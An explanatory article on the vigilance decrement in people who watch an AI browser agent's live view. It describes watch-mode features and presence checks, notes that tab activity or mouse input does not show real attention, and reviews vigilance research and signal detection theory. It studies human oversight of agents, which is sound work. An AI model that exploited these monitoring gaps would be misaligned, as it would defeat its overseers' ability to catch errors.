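# The vigilance decrement in people watching an AI agent's live browser view

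## What a person watching a browser agent is asked to do

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a user. The user types a request, such as an order for groceries or a search for flights, and the agent opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms until it finishes or needs help. Companies that offer browser agents usually let the user see the work as it happens, and many tell the user to monitor it. The reasons they give are that agents make mistakes and that attackers can misdirect them with instructions hidden in web pages (prompt injection).

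A user who follows this advice has to watch a display for something that seldom happens, a task psychologists have studied since the 1940s. People detect fewer of these events the longer they watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. How much it matters to someone watching a browser agent depends on what the agent does, what appears on the screen and what the person has to do about it.

### The agent's loop and the live view

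OpenAI released Operator, an early browser agent for consumers, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a model that takes in a web page as an image and operates it with a cursor and keyboard. Microsoft's programming guide, *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, explains how such a model runs in a loop. An application sends the model a task, and the model returns an action, such as a left click at a particular point on the screen. The application performs the action in the browser and sends back a screenshot of the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the model stops returning actions or the application ends it. Microsoft's sample program waits a second and a half after each click before taking the next screenshot.

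Newer agents can take larger steps. According to OpenAI's developer guide as of late 2026, one reply from the model can contain several actions, such as clicking a search field and then typing, and the application takes a screenshot only after performing them all. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write a short program, which can include loops and conditions, to operate the page. Someone watching such an agent may see the page change several times in quick succession, with no time to object in between.

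Suppose a user asks an agent to order groceries for delivery on Thursday evening. The agent fills the basket correctly but selects Wednesday evening for delivery. The shop's site highlights that slot, and the agent moves on to the payment page, where the date appears in one line of the order summary. This is an ordinary mistake. When OpenAI tested Operator on typical requests before adding safeguards, the agent's errors included setting a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordering a wrong food item. Google's help page for Chrome's browser agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, warns of similar errors, such as the wrong quantity of an item in the shopping cart.

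The live view is the streamed picture of the browser that the agent is operating. Operator and its successor, ChatGPT agent, streamed this picture from a remote browser. Chrome's agent works in a tab on the user's own computer, so the user looks at the page itself. According to 9to5Google (2026), that tab has a glow around it and a badge with a cursor and a sparkle, while a side panel lists what the agent is doing step by step. A button lets the user take over at any moment. With both kinds of agent, the user sees pages loading, a cursor moving and text filling a box.

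Much of the watching is slow and uneventful. In late 2025, Futurism reported that the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser took ten minutes to add three items to an Amazon cart and 16 minutes to find flights. These are isolated cases from an older product, and an agent that combines several actions in one step may well be quicker. At Atlas's pace, the user might watch the grocery order for ten or twenty minutes, and the wrong date might be on the screen for a few seconds.

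### Watch mode, from Operator to the products of late 2026

In Operator, OpenAI did more than advise users to watch the agent. On some websites, a feature called watch mode paused the agent when the user stopped supervising it. These were sites where OpenAI thought a mistake could do more harm, such as an email service, where the agent might accidentally share sensitive information. The agent kept working only while the user was active and stayed on the page. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused and a warning appeared. The user could resume the task after coming back. OpenAI did not state in the system card how long a user could go without touching anything before the software counted this as inactivity.

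ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's functions in July 2025, kept watch mode with some changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the mode came on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as an email or bank account the user had logged in to, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI added that it might revisit the requirement as it developed other safeguards and learned from use.

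Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT, followed in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) promised that the agent would pause "to ensure you're watching" on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explained that watch mode alerted the user that the site was sensitive, required the tab to be active, and paused the agent if the user moved away from the tab. This description does not mention inactivity, so a user who left the tab active and did nothing may have satisfied the rule.

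It is unclear how often watch mode came on. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes trying the agent the day after the launch on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on a bank's site. Neither site seemed to trigger watch mode, and the agent kept navigating after Willison switched to another application. Two sites are a small sample, and OpenAI had promised the pause only for "specific" sites, but a bank is the kind of site it had given as its example.

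The supermarket in the grocery order is even harder to classify. OpenAI's published examples of sensitive sites are email services and financial institutions, and a supermarket may not have counted as one. If it did not, the user who asked for Thursday could have left the room without interrupting anything.

OpenAI has since discontinued all three products. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* still describes watch mode beneath a notice that the agent is no longer available, and the Operator website is gone. Atlas's documentation described the pause on sensitive sites until at least June 2026. In July, OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that the browser would stop working on August 9, and it moved the browser's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

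OpenAI's main replacement is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the company's current agent for longer tasks. It runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user leaves the conversation or shuts the laptop. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. In July 2026 OpenAI restricted it to public sites that required neither sign-in nor payment. By August it could work inside accounts, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* confirmed that it can do so with the app closed. ChatGPT agent had required the user to stay while it worked in a signed-in account. OpenAI also offers a browser inside its desktop app, where the user can follow along on the same page ChatGPT sees. OpenAI mentions no watch mode in its help pages for either browser, though an undocumented check could exist.

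Of the large companies' current products, the agent in Microsoft's Edge browser is most similar to the old feature. Microsoft tells users on its Browse with Copilot help page that Copilot will ask them to monitor the work or take control on higher-risk sites, such as banking or email. Microsoft does not say there whether anything happens if the user agrees and then looks away. Google tells Chrome users that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk" but describes no mechanism for enforcing it. 9to5Google notes that Chrome users can visit other sites while the agent works.

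Anthropic relies more on permissions. Its *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which Claude waits for approval before each action, an automatic mode in which the software screens actions and asks only when needed, and a mode with no approvals. Anthropic also gives two pieces of advice on watching, each sensible on its own, but a user can't follow both during the same task. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* urges users to stay alert for suspicious behavior and stop the task at once if they see any, while *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* suggests leaving tedious work to run in the background "while you focus elsewhere".

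### What software can tell about a watcher

Microsoft's guide for programmers tells them to make sure that someone is actively monitoring the agent on sensitive sites. It suggests "user impression data", meaning records of what the site displayed to the user, as one way to check. A browser can provide similar evidence by registering whether a tab is in front, whether its window is the one in use, and when the user last moved the mouse or pressed a key.

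All of this shows that the browser view was available to someone who was probably nearby, but not whether that person took it in. A user can nudge the mouse now and then while reading a phone, or face the screen while thinking about something else. Both are lapses, meaning stretches in which the watcher does not take in the display at all, and even an eye-tracking camera would miss the second. A rule based on recent input can also treat a careful watcher as absent, because someone who sits still and reads every page closely produces no clicks or keystrokes.

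OpenAI compared watching an agent on a sensitive site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. Willison made much the same comparison, and wanted to see watch mode in action before counting it as a meaningful protection. The comparison fits in a way OpenAI may not have intended, since drivers can keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention.

### Four steps between an error and its correction

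To save the grocery order, the user has to do four things, and failing at any one of them lets the wrong date through.

- **Look.** The user's eyes and attention must be on the live view while the wrong date is visible. Someone who glances away as the agent clicks Wednesday has one more chance, when the date appears in the order summary.
- **Recognise the error.** Nothing about the page looks broken, since Wednesday evening is a perfectly good delivery slot. It is wrong only by comparison with the request, so the user must remember having asked for Thursday and notice the mismatch.
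- **Decide to act.** The user may suspect a mistake and still wait. Perhaps Thursday was full, or perhaps the agent will correct itself on the next page. Interrupting costs time, and the agent has been right about everything else in the basket.
- **Stop the agent in time.** The user must find the button and press it before the action takes effect.

To stop an error, the user must look, recognise it, decide to act, and act in time. The chance of stopping it is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the steps before it. As an illustration, if each probability were 90 percent, the user would stop about 66 percent of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Watch mode affects only the first step, and only whether the user is present to look.

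The time available to stop the agent varies considerably by task. Choosing the wrong delivery slot does little harm until the order goes through, which might leave a minute or more to intervene. But in OpenAI's early test of Operator, the agent twice removed labels from emails in bulk by mistake, and the damage was immediate.

Companies try to give users more time to intervene with confirmations, which stop the agent before a consequential step and ask the user to approve it. In OpenAI's evaluation on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that needed it, on average. Chrome's agent leaves the user to press the buy button. Because the agent waits, the user does not have to be looking at the right moment, but the other demands remain. A user who sees an order summary with the right groceries and the right total can approve it without reading the date.

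### Starting level and decline

The terms used in vigilance research fit the grocery order fairly well. A watch is one unbroken period of monitoring, measured in minutes from its start. The signal is the event the watcher should report, here the agent's error. The agent's correct clicks and page changes are harmless events that the watcher must also judge, and the event rate is the total number of signals and harmless events per minute. Reporting a date the agent got wrong is a hit, and stopping the agent over a correct date is a false alarm.

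The starting level is the share of signals that people detect at the beginning of a watch. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection from that level as the watch goes on. The share of errors a person misses at a given minute is therefore the share they would have missed at the start plus the fall in detection since then.

Suppose two users each watch many grocery orders. One catches 90 percent of the errors in the opening minutes and 70 percent after twenty minutes, while the other catches 50 percent throughout. Only the first shows a marked vigilance decrement, but that user still catches more errors after twenty minutes than the second does. An experimenter who measured only the decline would wrongly rank the second user higher.

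Browser tasks are often short. If detection takes half an hour to fall appreciably, a ten-minute order ends before the decrement has much effect, and the user may have little reason to worry about fatigue. But the user could still miss an error in the first minute, such as the agent choosing Wednesday instead of Thursday, because a small decline in detection doesn't show that detection was good to begin with.

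## How fast detection falls: the clock test and later experiments

The first evidence on how soon detection starts to fall came from watches much longer than an AI agent takes to order groceries. During the Second World War, British aircrew on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines, and they missed more blips as a patrol went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, notes that these observers were extensively trained and had strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why they were missing more blips. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates this request to 1943 and says Mackworth began by examining the operators' working conditions.

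### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth then built a laboratory version of the job, the clock test, and published the first results in 1948. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a clock face with no numbers or marks. Once a second, a black pointer moved 0.3 inches along the edge. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead. This double jump was the signal, and participants pressed a key when they saw it. In such tasks the signal is fairly weak, but people can see it clearly if someone alerts them to it.

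Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, says that the pointer was six inches long and that there were twelve signals in 20 minutes, though the more common figure is twelve per half hour. Either way, at most one movement in a hundred was a signal. The participants were military personnel, and the longest watch lasted two hours.

Participants in Mackworth's clock test detected fewer double jumps after the first half hour. Hemmerich and colleagues call the drop "steep", and Shalev writes that performance declined "drastically". *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more gradually for the rest of the session. Mackworth also found that a break or feedback could reverse some or all of the decline.

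The clock test shows that people get worse at this task within an hour, but it is a poor guide to the first few minutes because it averages the first half hour into a single score. If detection had already dropped by the fifth minute, that score would have been somewhat lower, but nobody could have told when the drop happened.

The count of hits also doesn't show how long people take to report a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, describes an early experiment in which people reported signals more slowly as a 40- to 50-minute watch went on. With the grocery order, detecting a problem late may be no better than missing it.

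### Where the fifteen-minute figure comes from

Many later authors give a more exact time course than the clock test could. They write that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. Both See and *Vigilance and Target Detection* attribute these figures to a 1974 article by the psychologist Warren Teichner. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues, 2021), which is about detecting the decline from brain activity, presents much the same figures as typical.

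The 1974 article appears to be based on a report that Teichner wrote for the US Office of Naval Research two years earlier. The report explains where the numbers come from, and they are less well supported than their wide use suggests.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies published from 1950 to 1971. All used simple visual signals, such as a light that brightened or a pointer that swung too far, and the watchers always knew roughly where to look. Teichner plotted the percentage of signals detected against time on watch, and the points were scattered with almost no trend. Sorting the studies by signal rate, signal duration or event rate didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

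Teichner judged that hardly any experimenter had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, so there was no starting level from which to measure a loss. He used the highest detection rate that each study reported in the first 30 minutes as the starting level. A limit of five minutes would have been better, but very few studies reported a score that early.

This put the studies into bands, from those that started at 30 to 39 percent up to those that started at 90 percent or more. Teichner drew a curve through each band by eye. The curves looked fairly similar, so Teichner redrew them as a family, assuming that they had the same shape and differed only in starting level. The well-known numbers come from this idealized graph, where half of the loss occurs within 15 minutes, almost all of it by 35 minutes and the rest by 60. The total loss averages 10 percentage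 points.

Half of the loss is therefore about five points. On this curve, a watcher who detects 90 percent of signals at the start still detects about 85 percent after 15 minutes.

Using each study's best early score as the starting level can also create a false decline or hide a real one. Suppose a group's true detection rate is 80 percent throughout, but by chance it scores 84, 78 and 79 percent in successive ten-minute blocks. With 84 as the starting level, the group appears to decline when it did not. Now suppose another group falls steadily from 95 to 80 percent in the first five minutes and stays there, but the experimenter reports one score for every 20 minutes. The first score is about 82 percent, which hides nearly all of the decline. Teichner conceded that the estimates were "undoubtedly in large error", though no other procedure had brought any consistency to the data.

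The redrawing also hid how the decline varied with the starting detection rate. In the studies that began above 90 percent, Teichner's original curve appeared to level off at about 70 percent and was close to a straight line after the first ten minutes. Detection fell by 20 points or more and kept falling for longer than the usual rule implies. The studies that began between 30 and 39 percent suggested no decline. When Teichner made the curves match, the idealized graph showed a slower decline than the original for the studies that started highest and a faster one for those that started lowest.

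Finally, the average excludes experiments with the sweep-clock task, in which a hand moves continuously and the signal is a brief pause. Teichner left these data out of the main graphs because the losses were usually far larger than in any other task. Some of the remaining studies also showed unusually large and lasting losses, and all of them required more work from the eyes, such as following a swinging pointer, moving between several positions or adapting to flashing lights. Teichner attributed the extra loss to visual fatigue and thought that practical monitoring jobs probably resembled these tasks more often than the less visually demanding ones. If so, the 10-point average is too low for many real monitoring jobs.

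### Declines within the first minutes

Some experiments have found much faster declines. In 1963 the psychologist Harry Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a decline that would otherwise have appeared after five or ten minutes was visible from the first signal. In 1983 Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang tested people with degraded images, and in 2000 Temple and colleagues used a 12-minute task. Both found that performance could drop within about five minutes.

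These results show that detection doesn't always hold steady for the first 15 minutes. They are weaker evidence about how fast it falls in ordinary monitoring, because researchers often make short tasks hard on purpose. Children and people with brain injuries may not be able to sit through an hour-long test, and a harder task makes the decline start early enough to measure in a short one.

Shalev considers it an open question whether the decline over minutes in short tasks is the same phenomenon as the decline over an hour in long ones. The slower decline might be a distinct effect of long, repetitive and boring work. If so, neither kind of experiment would be a sure guide to someone who watches a browser agent for 15 minutes, since that falls between the two test lengths.

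Common ways of scoring a vigilance session tend to obscure the first minutes, where more data would help. Kamrud and colleagues mention that researchers often divide a session into four equal parts. In one task their team used, people judged whether two aircraft were on a collision course, with 1,600 pictures shown at two-second intervals. That takes about 53 minutes, so each quarter would last more than 13 minutes, and an agent could finish a short order within the first quarter. Hemmerich and colleagues find in their review that performance usually drops steeply at first and then levels off or declines more slowly. They also point to the need for finer measurements over time.

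### What speeds up or slows the decline

The pace of events, or event rate, has a large effect on performance, and some researchers consider it the most powerful influence among the properties of the display, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. When people have to judge an event every two seconds instead of every 12, they detect fewer signals, respond more slowly and tend to show a steeper decline. Detection was still worse at the faster pace when several experimenters kept signals a constant share of the events, so the effect is not only due to signals making up a smaller share.

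A fast pace is harder to cope with when the watcher has to rely on memory. See describes an experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues (1987) in which people watched pairs of bars at 6, 12, 24 or 48 events per minute. In one version, the signal was a pair with one bar taller than usual, so the watcher could compare the two bars on the screen. In the other, both bars were taller, and the watcher had to remember the normal height, much as a user has to remember asking for Thursday. The percentage of signals detected held steady up to 24 events per minute when people could compare the bars directly, but it had already dropped at that rate when they had to rely on memory.

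If events come at regular intervals, people can rest briefly between them without missing anything. When researchers made the intervals irregular, people had to watch continuously and typically detected fewer signals.

Faint signals are easier to miss and can make detection less stable over time. Loeb and Binford (1963) asked people to listen for a slightly louder pulse in a series of sound pulses, with a difference of 2.1, 3.6 or 5.1 decibels depending on the condition. The larger the difference, the fewer signals people missed and the steadier their performance. Other experimenters made the signal stronger halfway through a watch, and detection improved. An earlier experiment by See had shown that this can reverse the decline for visual signals.

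In an experiment by Warm and colleagues (1970), people detected fewer than a quarter of signals that lasted half a second but nearly all of those that lasted four seconds. Extending the signals to eight seconds brought no further gain. These are overall detection rates, so they do not show how quickly performance fell. Teichner's report reproduces a 1963 experiment by C. H. Baker that does, using a clock hand that swept around once a second and paused about once every three minutes. When the pause lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, detection mostly fell over the watch by about as much as Teichner found in other tasks. When the pause was shorter, the losses were very large. A wrong delivery date that stays on the screen for several seconds is a long signal by these standards, though a person has to read it as well as see it.

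Uncertainty about where the signal will appear reduces detection too. People sensibly focus more on the places where signals are most likely, but this makes them more likely to miss a signal elsewhere.

Complicated displays don't always produce the fastest declines, although Jerison's three displays did. In several experiments by J. A. Adams and colleagues, people spent several hours monitoring 6 to 36 sources, any of which could present a signal at any moment, and showed little or no decline. Later researchers also reduced the decline by making a task more mentally demanding, but the decline returned when the demand became too great. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats this as an unsolved puzzle. It also points out that the people in Adams's experiments missed plenty of signals, so their performance was steady but not especially good, like that of the second user in the grocery example.

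Extensive practice may protect against the decline if it makes detection automatic, meaning fast and nearly effortless. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect certain targets automatically. Their performance on those targets then stayed stable throughout the watch, declining only on tasks that still required deliberate effort.

The evidence on sleep loss is less direct. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) studied operators who identified aircraft entering Canadian airspace for NORAD, the joint air defense organization of the United States and Canada. The researchers inserted simulated aircraft tracks into the live picture so they knew what the operators should detect. Time on task had no overall effect on detection, but detection did decline among operators on the midnight shift (midnight to 7 a.m.). Those operators may have been short of sleep,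 but they were also working when most people are asleep, and the comparison can't separate the effect of sleep loss from that of the hour.

A study of ships' officers has a similar limitation. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) had 30 officers stand watch in a realistic bridge simulator for eight days, with four hours on duty followed by eight hours off. The officers took a separate attention test at the start and end of each watch, and they reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end. This suggests that four hours of duty reduced their alertness, but the test did not measure how many hazards they missed on the bridge.

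### What the averages hide

Besides the NORAD study, other research has looked for an overall decline and found none. Teichner located only two acceptable sets of data from simulations of radar work, the job that started the field, and detection did not fall in either. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory published an influential paper arguing that people become more cautious about reporting a signal as a watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate point out that even there, the share of signals participants detected did not decline.

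Teichner's pooled studies varied widely as well. Many showed losses much greater than 10 points, and about as many showed smaller ones. In some, detection dropped and then recovered before the watch ended. An average loss of 10 points summarizes such results reasonably well but predicts the loss on any one task poorly.

Practice may account for some of the variation. Participants in these experiments typically had a short orientation and then one or two sessions. Two studies that Teichner cites found that people missed considerably fewer signals after practice. Teichner also suspected, from experience as a participant, that motivation falls with each new session, which would work against the benefit of practice. A single session can't show which effect would be larger for a radar operator, or for someone who uses a browser agent every day.

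Averages also don't show how each person's attention varies during a watch. See describes a study by Donald and Donald (2011) in which 42 working security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond processing plants, looking for four behaviors, such as someone picking up a small object. The operators alternated between engagement and disengagement. About 23 percent lost concentration at some point in the first half hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third.

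Those figures describe concentration, and the operators' detection rates may have followed a different course. Still, they suggest how a smooth group curve could arise from people whose individual performance is uneven. Ten watchers might each detect every signal while paying attention and none while inattentive. If one is inattentive in the tenth minute and three are in the fortieth, the group's average detection rate falls from 90 to 70 percent, although nobody has gradually become worse at detecting signals. In this example, the 90 percent at minute ten is the chance that the person watching a grocery order is paying attention when the wrong date appears, not that person's level of attention.

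## What changes in the watcher: discrimination, caution or looking away

Someone may detect fewer signals late in a watch for at least three reasons. They may have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, they may want more evidence before reporting a signal, or they may have stopped looking for part of the time. The hit rate falls in all three cases, so it can't show which occurred. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, complain that vigilance researchers have often measured only hits and then blamed every miss on "attention".

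### Separating discrimination from caution

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have tried to separate these causes with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, each event gives the watcher some evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence than harmless events on average, but the amount varies, so a weak signal can give less evidence than an odd-looking harmless event. The watcher sets a cutoff and reports every event whose evidence exceeds it.

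In the grocery order, the evidence is the user's sense that the date on the screen doesn't match the request. That sense is usually stronger when the date is wrong. But a user who only vaguely remembers the request may feel some doubt about a correct date and very little about a wrong one.

Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average evidence from harmless events. The criterion (c) is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. If c is zero, the watcher leans toward neither answer. If it is positive, the watcher leans toward staying silent. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, use the standard formulas:

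d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of signals that the watcher reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the watcher reports. The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve below which that share of the curve's area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(2%) is −2.054. The formulas assume that the evidence from signals and the evidence from harmless events follow bell curves of equal width.

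Suppose a user starts by catching 80 percent of an agent's errors and wrongly stopping 2 percent of its correct actions. Then d′ is 0.842 + 2.054, or 2.90, and c is 0.61. Later the user catches only 60 percent of the errors. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| | Hits | False alarms | False alarms per 200 harmless events | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 2% | 4 | 2.90 | 0.61 |
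| Later, with worse discrimination | 60% | 2% | 4 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Later, with more caution | 60% | 0.5% | 1 | 2.83 | 1.16 |
| Later, not looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 1.5% | 3 | 2.42 | 0.96 |

If false alarms stay at 2 percent, d′ drops from 2.90 to 2.31, which means the user has become worse at telling wrong dates from right ones. The criterion also rises, although the user is as ready as before to stop the agent over a correct action. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the average for signals and the average for harmless events. The cutoff has not moved, but the average for signals has moved closer to the average for harmless events, and this has shifted the midpoint.

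If false alarms fall to 0.5 percent, d′ barely changes, but c nearly doubles. The user can tell the agent's correct actions from its incorrect ones about as well as before but is more reluctant to interrupt.

### Why so few false alarms cause trouble

In this example, worse discrimination and greater caution differ by three false alarms in 200 harmless events, a difference small enough for chance to hide easily. A user with a true false-alarm rate of 2 percent will make two or fewer false alarms in nearly a quarter of such watches, and one with a rate of 0.5 percent will make three or more in about one watch in twelve.

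Sensitivity (d′) is harder to estimate when people make no false alarms, which is common in vigilance experiments. The calculation uses z of the false-alarm rate, and z(0%) is minus infinity, so researchers have to substitute another rate. Robison and colleagues replace zero with 1 percent, a common kind of correction. Suppose a watcher becomes more cautious, so that hits fall from 80 to 60 percent and the true false-alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.2 percent. In a block of 75 harmless events, this watcher will probably make no false alarms, and the correction will put the rate back at 1 percent. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.17 to 2.58 although the true value has hardly changed, so growing caution looks like a loss of sensitivity.

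### The disagreement that began in 1963

Two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that participants grew more cautious but did not lose sensitivity, though these participants also did not detect fewer signals over time. J. F. Mackworth (not the Norman Mackworth of the clock test) and Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell when people watched a continuously moving clock hand for brief pauses.

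Too few false alarms can't easily explain the drop in sensitivity that Mackworth and Taylor found. According to Klein and Feltmate, most versions of Mackworth and Taylor's task produced a substantial number of false alarms. Sensitivity also fell in a forced-choice version, where participants had to pick an answer every time, so reluctance to report could not have affected the result.

Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and after each flash participants had to say whether it was a signal and whether they were sure. These confidence ratings provided far more information than an occasional key press would have, but d′ again did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity might decline only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments, but Klein and Feltmate find this highly unlikely. Mackworth and Taylor had seen sensitivity fall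 in both easy and hard versions of their task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were between the two in difficulty.

Jane Mackworth's later experiments suggested that whether discrimination (d′) declined depended on the display. When the signal was a brighter flash, d′ fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1968 she compared a continuous clock with the jumping clock from Norman Mackworth's famous vigilance experiment, and d′ fell only on the continuous one. Poorer discrimination may therefore have had little to do with the decline he found.

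In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 recent studies. Watchers consistently grew more cautious, and this often accounted for the whole decline in hits. Swets thought a loss of sensitivity was not very likely with typical displays. In the studies that did find a reliable loss, sensitivity (d′) fell by about 20 percent.

### Fast events and comparison from memory

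Parasuraman and Davies tried to work out which tasks produced those losses. They sorted vigilance tasks by four properties: the event rate, the sense involved, the number of sources to monitor and the type of comparison (as listed by Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017, in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*). In a simultaneous task, the watcher can see or hear everything needed for the comparison at once. In a successive task, the watcher compares each event with a remembered standard, as in the experiment by Lanzetta and colleagues where both bars were taller than usual.

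Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for one with a tone in it. In the successive task, they heard a series of tones and listened for one slightly louder than the rest. Hits and false alarms fell over three 15-minute blocks in both tasks and at both speeds, which suggests that people grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task, where people had to remember the normal loudness, and only at the faster rate.

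This left open whether memory was responsible, because only the simultaneous task involved picking a sound out of noise. Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of lights. When both lights in the signal were slightly dimmer than usual, people had to remember the usual brightness, and d′ fell. When only one was dimmer, they could compare it with the other, and d′ stayed steady. Someone checking a delivery date also has to compare it with one they remember, though pages don't change at a steady 30 times a minute.

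In 1995, See, Howe, Warm and Dember concluded that Parasuraman's rule was too narrow. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first and divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the data. The result averaged 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

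See and colleagues concluded that people lose sensitivity in many kinds of vigilance task, not only in fast successive tasks, as Parasuraman had held. The average loss was 0.72 in the 45 fast successive conditions with sensory signals, such as a change in brightness. It was 0.74 in the 30 fast simultaneous conditions with sensory signals, and 0.91 in seven slow ones.

An effect size of 0.71 measures the loss of sensitivity relative to the noise in the data, so a small loss that occurs very regularly can produce a large effect size. It does not mean that people lost 71 percent of their sensitivity, and it can't be converted into a number of missed signals. In the tasks most similar to checking a date, people compared letters, digits or other symbols with a remembered standard. Only eight of the 138 conditions used such tasks, and their average effect size was a little under 0.8.

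Many researchers whose studies See and colleagues included in their meta-analysis had measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′ that supposedly requires fewer assumptions. Klein and Feltmate describe later simulations in which A′ fell whenever a neutral watcher became more cautious, even though the watcher's true sensitivity stayed the same. Some of the sensitivity losses in the meta-analysis may therefore have been increases in caution.

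### The lure words

Thomson, Besner and Smilek made a similar argument in 2016, but about false alarms. They claimed that in many modern vigilance tasks, which tend to be short and easy, people make so few false alarms at the start that the rate has no room to fall. As people grow more cautious, only their hit rate drops, so d′ falls as if they had become less sensitive.

*Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) describes a task designed to produce more false alarms. A new word appeared every 1.3 seconds and stayed on the screen for a fifth of a second. Participants had to respond to four-legged animals, such as "llama" and "squirrel", which made up 10 of the 100 words in each of five blocks. For one group, the other 90 words were things like "apple" and "phone". For the other group, 10 of those 90 words were lures, animals without four legs,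 such as "canary" and "lobster".

When Thomson and colleagues included all the words in their calculations, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, which drew enough false alarms for a decline to show up, people became more cautious but didn't lose sensitivity.

Fraulini and colleagues replied that the lures had changed the task. Signal detection theory, as used here, divides events into signals and harmless events, but the second group had to judge three categories: four-legged animals, lures and ordinary words. A person might use one cutoff to separate animals from ordinary words such as "apple", and another to separate four-legged animals such as "llama" from lures such as "lobster". That gives three sensitivities to measure, and Thomson and colleagues had measured only one. Their calculation also ignored the ordinary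 words, which participants had spent most of the session judging.

They also pointed out that a shortage of false alarms distorts c as well as d′, since both formulas use F. Counts too low to show a loss of sensitivity are therefore also too low to show that caution is the real cause. This is a fair objection to inferring growing caution from the same sparse data, but it is less persuasive against the lure experiment, which Thomson and colleagues designed to produce more false alarms.

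The same five critics then ran the word task themselves, with 130 students in a laboratory. Over the session, people became more cautious and hits declined, although hits partly recovered after the third block in the group with lures. On this task, sensitivity rose whether Claypoole and colleagues used d′, A′ or the calculation for lures alone.

Other tasks may be different. Thomson and colleagues limited their title to "modern" vigilance tasks, and Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini's team that Thomson's team passed over much of the older literature. Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result is hard to explain by caution or a lack of false alarms.

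Robison's team has since reported a clear drop in d′. For nine minutes, 595 students watched for a zero among Ds and backward Ds, each flashed for 40 milliseconds on a patterned background. Without feedback, d′ fell by about 0.17 per block. If people were only becoming more cautious, false alarms should have fallen too, but if anything they rose slightly. Among students who saw their accuracy after each block, d′ fell by only about 0.03 per block. But a falling d′ may also mean that people had stopped looking at some of the characters.

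### Measuring lapses

Signal detection theory normally assumes that the watcher takes in every event. Jerison and Pickett questioned this in 1963, when they suggested that people watching a display keep deciding whether to attend to it.

The last row of the table shows what happens to the formulas when a user looks only three quarters of the time. While looking, this user still catches 80 percent of errors and makes false alarms on 2 percent of correct actions, so the overall rates are 60 and 1.5 percent. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, which wrongly suggests that the user has become worse at spotting errors and more cautious. The user's false alarms have dropped from four to three, and no realistic experiment on one person could distinguish that from no change.

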